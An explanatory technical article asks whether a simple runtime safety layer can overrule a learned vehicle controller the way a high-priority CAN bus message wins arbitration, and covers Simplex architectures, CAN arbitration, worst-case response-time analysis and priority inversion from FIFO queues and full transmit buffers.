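# Can a simple safety layer overrule a learned controller the way a high-priority message wins a CAN bus?

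## What would it mean for a safety layer to have priority over a learned controller?

Most vehicles now use a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires over which the brakes, engine, steering and other electronic units exchange short messages. Each message has a fixed priority. If two units start to send at the same moment, the higher-priority message goes through undamaged and the other unit tries again afterwards.

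Some of the commands sent over such wires now come from neural networks, which learn to drive from recorded examples or by trial and error. Such a network can drive well for a long time and then fail in a way nobody foresaw. A common remedy is to add a much simpler program that can overrule the network when a command looks dangerous. If this arrangement followed CAN, the simple program would have a fixed, higher priority, so it would win every conflict by design. Whether the analogy holds depends on what "winning" means at the point where a command turns into motion.

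### From sensor to actuator

An automated car or robot runs a loop, and each pass through it is called a command cycle. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own motion. A controller turns the measurements into a command, such as a speed or a steering angle. A message carries the command to an actuator, such as a brake, steering motor or wheel drive, which executes it. The machine moves, and the loop repeats.

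*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two complete loops of this kind. One balances a pendulum upright and needs a new command every 4 milliseconds because the rod falls quickly. The other drives a small rover down a corridor and runs every 100 milliseconds, matching the rate of its LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

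In each cycle, the rover's LiDAR returns up to 300,000 points. A program discards points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. A neural network takes these distances and returns a forward speed and a turning rate. Based on the same distances, a safety program passes the speed on, lowers it, or stops the rover. An adapter then puts the result on the motors' CAN bus.

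The network is the learned controller, which means that its behaviour comes from training. The researchers trained it in simulation, with a reward for progress along the corridor, a penalty of 100 points for a collision and a bonus of 300 for reaching the end. Nobody wrote a rule about when to slow down for a wall. More than 10,000 numerical weights determine what the network does near one, and this is a very small network. In cars, a learned controller may handle every step from the camera images to the planned path.

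The safety layer is a simple program with no learning. It checks the state of the machine or the learned command, and can block, limit or replace that command. The rover's safety layer divides the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outermost zone caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone caps it at 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the innermost zone triggers a stop, and a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network may drive again.

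Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the general form of a safety layer in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The main controller produces a desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>. The safety layer takes *u*<sub>des</sub> and the current state *x* of the machine (position, speed and so on) and returns *u*<sub>act</sub>, the command that goes to the actuator. The layer must keep the machine within its safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> close to *u*<sub>des</sub>. The two commands are usually identical. In one well-known version, the Simplex architecture, the layer switches to a simple backup controller when the state comes too close to a limit.

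### Why engineers hesitate to rely on the learned controller alone

One reason is that learned controllers can perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. They built 100 pairs of short routes with the same road and traffic, but one route in each pair contained something that the standard simulator does not offer, such as an animal crossing the street or hay bales across both lanes. On the altered routes, the models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. One of them, SimLingo, fell from 79% to 55%.

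Some individual failures are more informative than the average. In one scene, a model correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and hit it. In another, a wall stood across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it, and the four strongest models' scores fell from near perfect to zero. One of the four had LiDAR data, and a printed picture does not change a laser's distance reading, so a simple rule such as "brake if something solid is closer than the stopping distance" should have been enough for that model.

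These results come from a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that they transfer directly to real roads. A planner with hand-written rules lost only 1.8% in the same test, but the comparison was unfair because the planner received exact positions from the simulator and the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenes. Driving systems on public roads also have trouble with rare situations, whatever role their learned parts play. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

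The other reason is variable computing time. Manufacturers design the processors and software that run neural networks to be fast on average, and an occasional result can arrive much later than usual. Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, ran one image-recognition network 100,000 times on each of several processors, always with the same input. On an embedded graphics board of a kind used in robots, the slowest run took up to 4.4 times as long as the median run, and on one data-centre processor it took 23.6 times as long. Since the input never changed, the hardware and the operating system must have caused the variation. Que and colleagues conclude that the delay of such a processor "can be measured but not bounded". In real traffic the input changes too, and computing time also depends strongly on the number of objects in view and the complexity of the scene, according to *Toward the Right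 Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests how much lateness a car can tolerate by adding an artificial delay to a driving network. With up to 100 milliseconds of delay, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds collisions rose sharply, and at 200 milliseconds the car completed 8% of its routes at best. Suppose a network usually answers in 40 milliseconds, well within the range the car tolerated. A run that takes 4.4 times as long needs 176 milliseconds, which is longer than the delay at which collisions rose sharply. A single late answer does less harm than a constant delay, but an engineer who cannot put a limit on the delay cannot rule out several late answers in a row.

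### Why a small set of rules is easier to verify

A safety layer only has to keep the machine out of a defined set of dangerous states. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main advantage of this narrow task is that engineers can verify the layer without considering comfort, speed or route. The verification work does not grow with the learned controller, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the network. The company comma.ai applies the same reasoning to openpilot, its driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, it tells users that they may change the neural network freely as long as they leave the small safety program and the driver monitoring alone.

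The rover's safety layer can do four things to a speed command: leave it unchanged, cap it at one value, cap it at a lower value, or stop the rover. A tester can work through all four, but no comparable list exists for the network.

The safety layer's timing is also easier to control. Nesti and colleagues measured 10,000 control cycles of the pendulum, each lasting 4,000 microseconds. The safety layer's check consists of one formula, which never took more than 0.4 microseconds, and a short set of switching rules, which never took more than 3.2. The path through the neural network and back took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest pass had only 24 microseconds to spare, even though the network has just 769 adjustable parameters. The measurements do not prove an upper limit for the safety layer, but a short program on its own processor core is much less likely to take unexpectedly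 long.

A safety layer with few rules and coarse measurements has to be cautious, so it will intervene when it doesn't need to. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, accept that learned components have rare faults that make them unsuitable for safety-critical work on their own, but they call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. A proof about the layer's rules also doesn't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance, and a guarantee based on a mathematical model of the vehicle no longer holds if the real vehicle behaves differently. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a safety layer where a simple controller could do the whole job, since the layer adds cost and more parts that can fail.

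### A contest with a known winner

The devices on a CAN bus, called nodes, have no central arbiter. When several start to send at once, the electrical behaviour of the wires determines, bit by bit during transmission, which one continues, and the others stop sending. The highest-priority message wins, and the vehicle's designers set the priorities in advance. It does not matter how many times a losing node has already tried or how complicated the calculation behind its message was. This makes CAN attractive as a model for a safety layer. A safety layer with the same kind of priority would overrule the learned controller because it ranked higher, without weighing its own confidence against the controller's.

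### Bus priority and command authority

In this comparison, "priority" could mean that the safety layer's message gets through first, or that the safety layer can act on the machine directly. Suppose a passenger in a car sees a child run into the road and shouts "brake". Everyone else stops talking and the driver hears the word at once, but the car slows down only if the driver presses the pedal. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car without saying anything, even while the pupil is still talking.

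The passenger's advantage corresponds to bus priority, the right to send first when several nodes try to transmit at once. The instructor's pedal corresponds to command authority, the power to decide what the actuator does regardless of the order in which messages arrive. A safety layer needs command authority, and it is not yet clear how much CAN's bus priority contributes to it.

Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning voice in the cockpit called out the altitude, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times over the radio to recover. Neither the warning system nor the instructor could move the controls, but Auto GCAS, which the Air Force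 had introduced on the jets less than two years earlier, could do so. It detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same division of power for learned controllers. The learned controller proposes an action, and its authority over the physical system remains conditional on the safety mechanism. That description doesn't depend on which of them sends its message first.

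### Four tests

A safety layer has priority over a learned controller, in the sense that matters for safety, if it meets four conditions.

1. The safety command must prevail whenever it conflicts with the learned one. Two commands conflict when the actuator cannot carry out both, as with "accelerate" and "brake". It should make no difference which arrives first, or how often the learned controller repeats its command.
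2. It must prevail within a known time. This means a limit that engineers can state before the vehicle drives, and an average does not count. The time runs from the dangerous event to the response of the actuator, so the bus accounts for only a part of it.
3. It must prevail when other parts fail. The learned controller may crash or flood the bus with messages, and a sensor may give false readings to both programs at once. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a broken navigation unit, which must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.
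4. The result must be safer than leaving the learned command alone. A safety layer that always wins, and wins promptly, can still brake hard for a shadow on a busy motorway.

A message bus can help with the first three conditions, which concern whether a command gets through and takes effect. The fourth concerns whether the command was right. High priority doesn't help with that, and it makes a wrong command harder to stop. Because of this risk, the developers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not start a recovery during landing or in-air refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off.

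## How does CAN choose a winner without damaging its message?

In the early 1980s, engineers at the German supplier Bosch looked for a data network for passenger cars and found none that met their requirements. Uwe Kiencke began to develop CAN in 1983, and he, Siegfried Dais and Martin Litschel presented it at the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) congress in Detroit in February 1986. Intel delivered the first CAN chip in 1987 and Mercedes-Benz has used CAN in its luxury cars since 1991, according to *History of CAN technology* by CAN in Automation, the association of CAN users and manufacturers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard, ISO 11898, in November 1993.

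When several nodes transmit at once, arbitration lets one message through intact. It relies on an electrical property of the bus and a rule that every node follows.

### A 0 overrides a 1

A CAN bus has two states, dominant (0) and recessive (1). If any node sends a 0, all nodes read 0. They read 1 only if every node that is sending sends a 1. The value on the bus is therefore the logical AND of all the bits sent at that moment:

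*b*<sub>bus</sub> = *b*<sub>1</sub> AND *b*<sub>2</sub> AND … AND *b*<sub>n</sub>

In the usual wiring, a node that sends a 0 drives the two wires about 2 volts apart. A node that sends a 1 does not drive them, and resistors bring the difference back to zero (Hartwich, 2020, *Introducing CAN XL into CAN Networks*). One node sending a 0 is therefore enough to put a 0 on the bus, however many others are sending 1s. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) does not specify the voltages and mentions light as an alternative. A lit lamp would then stand for 0 and an unlit one for 1, so a single lit lamp would be enough to produce a 0.

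### The procedure

A complete CAN message is called a frame. It begins with a start bit, which is always 0, followed by an 11-bit identifier, control bits, up to 8 bytes of data and checking bits. The identifier describes the content of the message, for example "wheel speed", and sets its priority. It does not specify the sender or the recipient. Every node receives every frame and picks out the ones it needs.

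A node with a message to send goes through the following steps.

1. It waits until the bus is idle. Every frame ends with seven 1s, and a pause of three more must follow before a new frame may begin.
2. It sends the start bit. All other nodes synchronise their bit timing to the leading edge of the first start bit on the bus.
3. It sends the identifier, beginning with the most significant bit, and reads the bus during each bit.
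4. If it reads the value it has sent, it carries on.
5. If it has sent a 1 and reads a 0, it has lost. It must withdraw "without sending one more bit", and it receives the rest of the winning frame like any other node.
6. It tries again when the bus is next idle.

Simultaneous starts are more common than they may seem because Bosch requires a node whose message became ready during another frame to start in the first bit after the pause. If messages at three nodes become ready at different times during one long frame, all three start together after the pause.

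The CAN controller, the circuit that carries out these steps, is often on the same chip as the node's processor. The specification allows no modifications to the part of the protocol that includes arbitration, so the software that wrote the message cannot change how arbitration works.

### Three nodes start together

Suppose a safety unit sends a brake request with the identifier 0x123, a driving computer sends a speed command with 0x12B, and a door module reports its status with 0x1A0. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits, though the first digit here stands for only three because the identifiers have 11 bits. The bus has just become idle, and all three nodes send their start bit at the same time.

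| Identifier bit | Brake request 0x123 | Speed command 0x12B | Door status 0x1A0 | Bus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all continue |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all continue |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all continue |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | door module withdraws |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | both continue |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | both continue |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | both continue |
| 8 | 0 | **1** | – | 0 | driving computer withdraws |
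| 9 | 0 | – | – | 0 | safety unit sends alone |
| 10 | 1 | – | – | 1 | safety unit sends alone |
| 11 | 1 | – | – | 1 | safety unit sends alone |

The bus column is identical to the column for 0x123, so the winning message is undamaged. Whenever another node sent a different bit, it was a 1 that the winner's 0 overrode. A receiver cannot tell from the result that there was a contest. The contest took no extra time, since the safety unit had to send its identifier anyway. At 500 kbit/s, a bit lasts 2 microseconds, and the safety unit was the only node still sending within 18 microseconds of starting.

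The node with the lowest identifier always wins, however many nodes take part, as long as their identifiers differ. Nodes send their identifiers most significant bit first, so at the first bit where the lowest identifier differs from another, the lowest has a 0 and the other has a 1. The node with the higher identifier therefore withdraws at that bit or earlier, and the node with the lowest identifier never reads a 0 when it has sent a 1.

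Each message on the bus has its own priority, so a single node can send an urgent message under a low identifier and a routine one under a high identifier. Whether a message wins also depends on which others are waiting at the time. In the example, the speed command would have won if the safety unit had nothing to send.

### What happens if two nodes use the same identifier

Arbitration guarantees a single winner only if the identifiers differ. If two nodes start sending the same identifier at the same time, neither withdraws during the 11 bits, and both go on to send their data.

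Suppose both nodes send the identifier 0x123, one with the data byte 01100100 and the other with 00000000. Their first data bits match, but at the second, one node sends a 1 and reads a 0. In the identifier, this would mean that the node had lost and should withdraw, but in the data it counts as a transmission error, because the Bosch specification exempts only the arbitration field and one acknowledgement bit from error checking. The node responds with six 0s in a row. Senders normally insert an opposite bit after every five identical bits, so six 0s break the format rules and all nodes discard the frame.

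Both senders then automatically repeat their messages as soon as the bus is free. Unless something else separates them, they start together again and collide at the same bit, and each failure raises the error counts that can eventually disconnect a node. Having more 0s in its data doesn't give a message priority, so neither message arrives. If the two frames match in every bit, no error occurs and the receivers get what looks like a single frame.

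The one permitted exception is a request for data, which a node makes by sending a frame that contains no data but has the identifier of the message it wants. If the request and the data frame start together, a single bit after the identifier gives priority to the data frame.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the current edition of ISO 11898-1, defines the identifier as a "unique label reflecting the priority" of a frame. The bus does not enforce this uniqueness, so the vehicle's designers must ensure it when they assign identifiers. According to the 1991 specification, engineers could add nodes without changing any existing ones. The current standard limits this to nodes that send no data frames and need no additional data from the others. A safety unit that sends commands does not qualify, so its designers must reserve an unused identifier that is lower than those of the messages the unit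 has to beat.

Nothing outside a node forces it to withdraw after it loses. If a faulty node kept sending, its 0s would overwrite the winner's 1s. The rightful winner would then withdraw if this happened during the identifier, or detect an error and destroy the frame if it happened later. CAN priority therefore depends on the losing nodes' CAN controllers withdrawing, though the software above those controllers can be wrong about everything else.

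### A bit has to cross the whole bus and come back

A node can recognise that it has lost only if the other node's 0 reaches it before it reads the bus. Consider two nodes at opposite ends. The first node's start bit takes some time to arrive at the second, which sets its timing by it and therefore runs slightly late. Its bits need the same time again to travel back. The first node has to wait for both journeys before it reads, and Bosch sets aside a part of every bit for this:

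*t*<sub>prop</sub> = 2 × (*t*<sub>line</sub> + *t*<sub>receiver</sub> + *t*<sub>driver</sub>)

Here *t*<sub>line</sub> is the signal's travel time along the wire, and the other two terms are the delays in the electronics that read and drive it. If the bit is too short, the first node reads its own 1 before the other node's 0 arrives. Both nodes then keep transmitting, and the contest has no single winner.

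This limits the product of the bus's speed and length. At 1 Mbit/s, a bit lasts 1,000 nanoseconds. *The CAN Bus*, a guide from the CAN equipment manufacturer Kvaser, gives a maximum length of about 40 metres at that speed. CAN in Automation's *CANopen lower layers*, which covers a protocol used mainly in industrial machines, allows only 25 metres.

Delays in the electronics can account for the difference. *CAN with Flexible Data-Rate* (Hartwich, 2012) gives a signal delay of about 5 nanoseconds per metre of cable, plus up to 255 nanoseconds for the driver and receiver together. The formula then gives 2 × (200 + 255) = 910 nanoseconds for 40 metres and 2 × (125 + 255) = 760 for 25 metres. CANopen nodes should read each bit as close as possible to 87.5% of the way through, which is 875 nanoseconds at this speed. With the slowest permitted electronics, the signal's round trip would finish in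 time on a 25-metre bus but not on a 40-metre bus. Faster electronics allow a longer cable. Optical isolators, which some industrial networks use to separate circuits electrically, add more delay, and Beckhoff's *Bus length* gives a limit below 20 metres for networks that use them.

Slower buses can be much longer. At 125 kbit/s, each bit lasts eight times as long as at 1 Mbit/s, and Kvaser and CAN in Automation both give a maximum bus length of 500 metres.

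### Faster versions keep the same contest

For a long time this trade-off limited the speed of the whole frame, although only a small part of it needs slow bits. After arbitration, only one node sends until the receivers acknowledge the frame, so no other node's bits have to arrive in time. CAN FD (flexible data rate), which General Motors and Bosch began to develop in 2011, sends data faster during this period. Its nodes send the identifier at the ordinary rate, switch to shorter bits for the data, and switch back before the acknowledgement, because several receivers then send a 0 at the same time and signal delays matter again.

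CAN XL goes further in the same direction. Its development began in 2018 after a request from Volkswagen, and the 2024 edition of ISO 11898-1 includes it. All the figures in the table except the dates come from CAN in Automation's *Controller Area Network* (2025).

| Version | In the ISO standard since | Data per frame | Maximum rate after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical CAN | 1993 | up to 8 bytes | 1 Mbit/s |
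| CAN FD | 2015 | up to 64 bytes | 8 Mbit/s |
| CAN XL | 2024 | up to 2,048 bytes | 20 Mbit/s |

Arbitration has not become faster. It is limited to 1 Mbit/s in all three versions, and to 667 kbit/s with the line drivers needed for the highest data rates. Under the ISO standard, nodes still resolve simultaneous starts by comparing identifiers, and the standard still requires that "neither information nor time is lost". Because arbitration timing is the same, frames of all three kinds can compete on a suitable network. Hartwich notes that a CAN XL frame can lose to a frame in an older format in the format bits that follow the identifier.

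Older versions of CAN use one identifier both to rank a message and to describe its content. CAN XL has an 11-bit field only for priority and a separate 32-bit field for addressing or describing the content, as CAN in Automation's *CAN XL (extended data-field length)* explains. Designers can therefore choose a message's priority without considering how receivers will recognise it, but each priority value must still be unique.

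The other change is that, with the fastest drivers, the sender actively drives both bit values during the data phase, so a 0 no longer overrides a 1. A receiver that detects an error cannot interrupt the frame with a row of 0s, as it could in classical CAN, and has to wait until the bus is idle again. A 0 then overrides a 1 only in the parts of the frame that need it, mainly the contest at the start and the acknowledgement at the end.

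CAN FD has been in production cars since 2020, but the industry was still moving to it from classical CAN in September 2025. At that time, CAN XL chips existed only as engineering samples. Manufacturers install more than two billion CAN nodes a year.

### Only messages that are ready take part

A CAN node may not interrupt a frame that has already started, so a brake request that becomes ready one bit after the start of a door-status message must wait until that message ends. CAN in Automation's 2025 brochure says the highest-priority frame gets access to the network "without any delay", even under heavy load, which is accurate for a message that is ready when a contest begins. For the long frames of CAN XL, the association is developing an add-on that would let an urgent message interrupt a frame and let the sender resume that frame afterwards.

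A message can compete for the bus only once it is ready to send. If the bus becomes idle while the safety unit is still checking a distance reading, and the driving computer's speed command is ready, the speed command goes out first, even though its higher identifier gives it lower priority.

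## How long can the most urgent message still be delayed?

Even the most urgent message can be delayed, because nodes may not interrupt a frame. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) gives the formulas for the longest delay. It defines a message's worst-case response time as the longest possible time from the event that triggers the message until the nodes that need it have received it.

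### One frame in the way

The worst moment for a brake request to become ready is just after the longest of the less urgent frames has begun. An 8-byte frame with an 11-bit identifier has 111 bits, counting the pause after it but not the opposite bits that the sender inserts. An inserted bit can itself be the first of another five identical ones, so in the worst case the sender adds one bit for every four. That makes 24 extra bits here and a total of 135. For other lengths, the longest transmission time *C* is:

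*C* = (55 + 10*s*) × *t*<sub>bit</sub> for 11-bit identifiers

*C* = (80 + 10*s*) × *t*<sub>bit</sub> for 29-bit identifiers

Here *s* is the number of data bytes and *t*<sub>bit</sub> is the duration of one bit. At 500 kbit/s, the 135 bits take 270 microseconds. A frame with the same data and a 29-bit identifier, which CAN also allows, takes 320 microseconds.

The worst-case response time *R* has three parts:

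*R* = *J* + *w* + *C*

The queuing jitter *J* is the longest time the sender's software takes to react to the event and queue the message. The queuing delay *w* is the longest time the message then waits before its successful transmission begins, and *C* is its own transmission time. Without errors, *w* follows from:

*w* = *B* + Σ ⌈(*w* + *J*<sub>k</sub> + *t*<sub>bit</sub>) / *T*<sub>k</sub>⌉ × *C*<sub>k</sub>

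The blocking time *B* is the transmission time of the longest less urgent frame. The sum runs over all more urgent messages *k*, each with its own jitter *J*<sub>k</sub>, transmission time *C*<sub>k</sub> and shortest interval *T*<sub>k</sub> between triggering events. The brackets mean rounding up, and the rounded value is the number of times message *k* can be sent first. Since *w* appears on both sides, engineers start with *w* = *B* and recalculate until *w* stops changing.

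No higher-priority message can delay the most urgent message on the bus, so the sum is empty and the message waits only for a frame already being sent. If all frames carry 8 bytes and have 11-bit identifiers, a brake request with top priority waits up to 270 microseconds and takes another 270 to send, for a total of 540 microseconds plus jitter. A car at 100 km/h moves 1.5 centimetres in 540 microseconds. If one other message has higher priority than the brake request and is sent only once while the request waits, the total rises to 810 microseconds plus jitter.

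These formulas apply to classical CAN. The data in a full CAN XL frame takes 819 microseconds even at the maximum rate, so it can delay a brake request about three times as long as a full classical frame can. Berisa, Panjevic and colleagues compared the three versions of CAN in *Comparative Evaluation of Various Generations of Controller Area Network* and found no existing response-time analysis for CAN XL.

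### Each error adds up to 332 microseconds

The 540 microseconds assume that every frame arrives intact. For each error, Davis and colleagues allow up to 31 bits for the error signal and the recovery, plus the time to repeat the frame:

*E* = (31 × *t*<sub>bit</sub> + *C*<sub>max</sub>) × *F*

*F* is the number of errors that occur while the message is waiting or on the bus, and *C*<sub>max</sub> is the longest transmission time among the message itself and all more urgent ones. With 8-byte frames, each error adds up to 166 bits, or 332 microseconds at 500 kbit/s. The table shows the formulas' results for the most urgent message at three bus speeds, before adding jitter.

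| Bus speed | One frame | No errors | One error | Ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kbit/s | 1.08 ms | 2.16 ms | 3.49 ms | 15.44 ms |
| 500 kbit/s | 0.27 ms | 0.54 ms | 0.872 ms | 3.86 ms |
| 1 Mbit/s | 0.135 ms | 0.27 ms | 0.436 ms | 1.93 ms |

An error in the frame that is blocking the brake request adds less delay than an error in the brake request itself. After the error signal, the brake request wins the next contest, so it does not have to wait for the other frame to be resent.

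The table gives a limit only for a stated number of errors, but a sender repeats a damaged frame until the frame gets through or the sender's node disconnects itself. In *Improved Convolution-Based Analysis for Worst-Case Probability Response Time of CAN*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability that a response takes longer than a given time. They assume that errors occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, so a transmission of length *δ* is error-free with probability e<sup>−*λδ*</sup>. If errors hit one bit in a million on average, a 135-bit frame would fail about once in 7,400 attempts, and twice in a row about once in 45 million.

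The second figure holds only if one error does not make the next more likely. A damaged cable or a faulty node can spoil one attempt after another, making a long delay much more likely than calculated.

### The correction of the 1994 analysis

In the early 1990s, many engineers believed that CAN could guarantee prompt delivery only for the most urgent message. Carmakers typically used no more than 30 or 40% of a bus's capacity and relied on extensive testing. In 1994, Ken Tindell and Alan Burns adapted a method for scheduling programs on a single processor and used it to calculate a worst-case response time for every message. With these calculations, carmakers could use around 80% of a bus's capacity. Volvo used the method for its S80, and that work led to a commercial design tool.

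In 2007, Davis, Burns and colleagues showed that the method could give too low a limit. Their example has three messages on a 125 kbit/s bus, each with 7 data bytes and a transmission time of 1 millisecond. Message A has the highest priority, followed by B and then C. A becomes ready every 2.5 milliseconds, while B and C become ready every 3.5 milliseconds and must arrive within 3.25. The method gave a limit of 3 milliseconds for C, so C appeared to meet its deadline.

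| Time (ms) | Message on the bus | Messages that become ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A | A, B and C at 0 |
| 1–2 | B | – |
| 2–3 | C | A at 2.5 |
| 3–4 | A | B and C at 3.5 |
| 4–5 | B | – |
| 5–6 | A | A at 5 |
| 6–7 | C | – |

The first C arrives after 3 milliseconds, as calculated. The next becomes ready at 3.5 and arrives at 7, so it takes 3.5 milliseconds and misses its deadline. It is late because nodes cannot interrupt a frame. A became ready at 2.5 but had to wait for the first C to finish, which pushed A's transmission into the time the next C needed. The old method examined only the first C after the worst possible start. That would be enough if A could interrupt C, because nothing more urgent would then be waiting when C finished.

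The corrected method first calculates how long the bus stays continuously busy with messages at least as urgent as C. In this example, that period is 7 milliseconds. The method then calculates the response time of every instance of C that becomes ready in that period and takes the longest. Davis and colleagues also corrected the formula for frame length, which had not accounted for inserted bits leading to further inserted bits.

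The error in the old method does not affect the two most urgent messages on a bus. The method can give any less urgent message too low a limit, even when traffic is light. Davis and colleagues constructed a set of 100 messages that used less than 1% of the bus's capacity and for which the method still gave a wrong result, though they call this set somewhat pathological.

They considered missed deadlines in existing cars extremely unlikely. The commercial tool's calculations always included a delay from the longest possible frame, which was enough to cover the mistake. Engineers who had allowed for at least one error on the bus also had enough margin, as long as no error occurred.

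The episode was one reason later researchers had computers check such proofs. Fradet, Guo and Quinton's *CertiCAN* presents a program that checks the response times calculated by a commercial tool, and proves the program's method correct with the proof assistant Coq. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but engineers must still make sure that the real network meets the proof's assumptions.

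### A queue inside the node can cancel the priority

All the limits so far assume that each node enters its most urgent waiting message into arbitration. Tindell (2020) points out in *CAN Priority Inversion* that the CAN specification does not define how a controller chooses among its own messages, so this is not guaranteed. If a node keeps its outgoing messages in a first-in-first-out (FIFO) queue, a less urgent message can delay a more urgent one behind it, a problem called priority inversion.

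Suppose the safety unit also sends a routine status message with a high identifier, and therefore low priority, and this message is ahead of the brake request in the unit's queue. The brake request can't enter arbitration until the status message has been sent, and the status message loses to every more urgent frame from the other nodes. If 20 such frames are waiting, the brake request arrives after 6.21 milliseconds instead of 0.54, even though arbitration is working correctly. That time covers one frame already under way, the 20 others, the status message and the brake request itself, at 270 microseconds each.

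Tindell found FIFO ordering in the drivers of Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices, and in many other CAN drivers. One was in a self-driving car whose steering depended on a CAN frame arriving quickly. The two chips that the Zephyr drivers control sort frames by identifier by default, so the programmers had switched off the sorting that lets an urgent message go first.

There are understandable reasons to use FIFO queues. They are easier to write and put less load on the processor, as Davis explains in *Real-Time Scheduling and Automotive Networks*. The standard setup of SocketCAN, the CAN software in Linux, also requires FIFO order, according to Pisa in *CAN FD open source IP core*. Data too long for one frame travels in several frames with the same identifier, and these must stay in order. Tindell's solution is to keep a separate FIFO queue for each long message and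 pass its frames one at a time to a queue sorted by identifier.

In *Controller Area Network (CAN) Schedulability Analysis with FIFO queues* (2011), Davis, Kollmann and colleagues calculated how much extra bus speed FIFO queues would require in a car network with 10 electronic units and 85 messages. For each arrangement, they found the lowest bus speed at which every message would meet its deadline.

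| Arrangement | Lowest bus speed | Bus load at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| All units send their most urgent message first | 277 kbit/s | 84.5% |
| Two units use FIFO queues | 389 kbit/s | 60.1% |
| All units use FIFO queues | 654 kbit/s | 35.8% |
| No FIFO queues, but random priorities (average) | 731 kbit/s | 32.0% |

The network ran at 500 kbit/s, too slow for the last two arrangements. The researchers repeated the comparison with 10,000 randomly generated sets of 80 messages on eight nodes. The highest load at which every message met its deadline averaged 89.5% without FIFO queues, 62.7% with two and 28.4% with eight.

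Most of the loss comes from delays to other nodes' messages. To get one urgent message through a FIFO queue in time, designers must give high priority to every message that may be ahead of it, and those routine messages then delay urgent ones from other nodes. When the researchers kept the priorities chosen for the all-FIFO network but removed the queues, the bus still needed 608 kbit/s.

In a simulated hour of operation, the longest delays for messages in FIFO queues were often well below the calculated maximum, mainly because the worst combination of messages never came up. That combination may not come up during a test drive either, so the delays measured there can also fall short of the maximum.

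Where a single sorted queue is impractical, several FIFO queues can help if each holds messages with similar deadlines. In Davis's example, a gateway, which passes messages from one bus to another, has 38 messages to send. With one FIFO queue in the gateway, the network needed 388 kbit/s; with two, 285; and with three, 277, the same as with a sorted queue.

### Full buffers can have the same effect

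A sorted queue does not help if the hardware transmit buffers are full. The driver copies waiting messages into these few buffers, and the CAN controller takes the next frame from there. If less urgent messages occupy every buffer, the driver has to withdraw one to make room for the brake request. Some controllers cannot withdraw a message, and in other cases the driver or the software above it does not support withdrawal.

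*Schedulability Analysis of CAN with Non-abortable Transmission Requests* (Khan, Davis and Navet, 2011) gives an example with five messages of equal length. The most and the least urgent message share a node with a single buffer, and another node sends the three in between. The least urgent message is already in the buffer when the other four become ready. The three middle messages go first, then the least urgent one, and only then can the most urgent message enter the buffer. It arrives after five frame times, whereas the ordinary analysis predicts at most two. At 270 microseconds per frame, that is 1.35 milliseconds instead of 0.54.

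Khan and colleagues then applied their analysis to a standard test case based on a prototype car, with 17 messages and three buffers per node. Only one node had more than three messages to send. The most urgent message on the bus was the only one exposed to priority inversion, and it still met its deadline.

The effect was much larger in a realistic but computer-generated network of 79 messages for functions such as doors and seats, running at 125 kbit/s. With 12 buffers per node, the worst-case response time of the message with identifier 32 rose from 30.64 to 66.29 milliseconds, because message 69 could occupy the buffer it needed and other nodes had 27 messages with priorities between the two. With three buffers per node, the analysis could no longer guarantee all the deadlines.

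A node's more urgent messages are more exposed to this problem. If a node has three buffers, each of its three least urgent messages is always safe, because at most two others are less urgent and they cannot fill all the buffers. A node with no more messages than buffers is therefore safe, and a FIFO queue does no harm on a node that sends only one message. A safety unit that sends only its brake request avoids both problems. If it has to send more, its driver should keep the most urgent messages in the buffers and withdraw the least urgent one whenever a more urgent one arrives, as Tindell recommends.

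### Delays before and after the bus

Davis and colleagues (2007) give the example of a driver pressing the brake pedal. One unit reads the pedal switch and sends a message, and another receives it and turns on the brake lights, all within a few tens of milliseconds. The queuing jitter *J* covers the sender's share of the delay. *R* includes only the delay until the message arrives, so engineers have to add the longest time the receiving program takes to produce its output.

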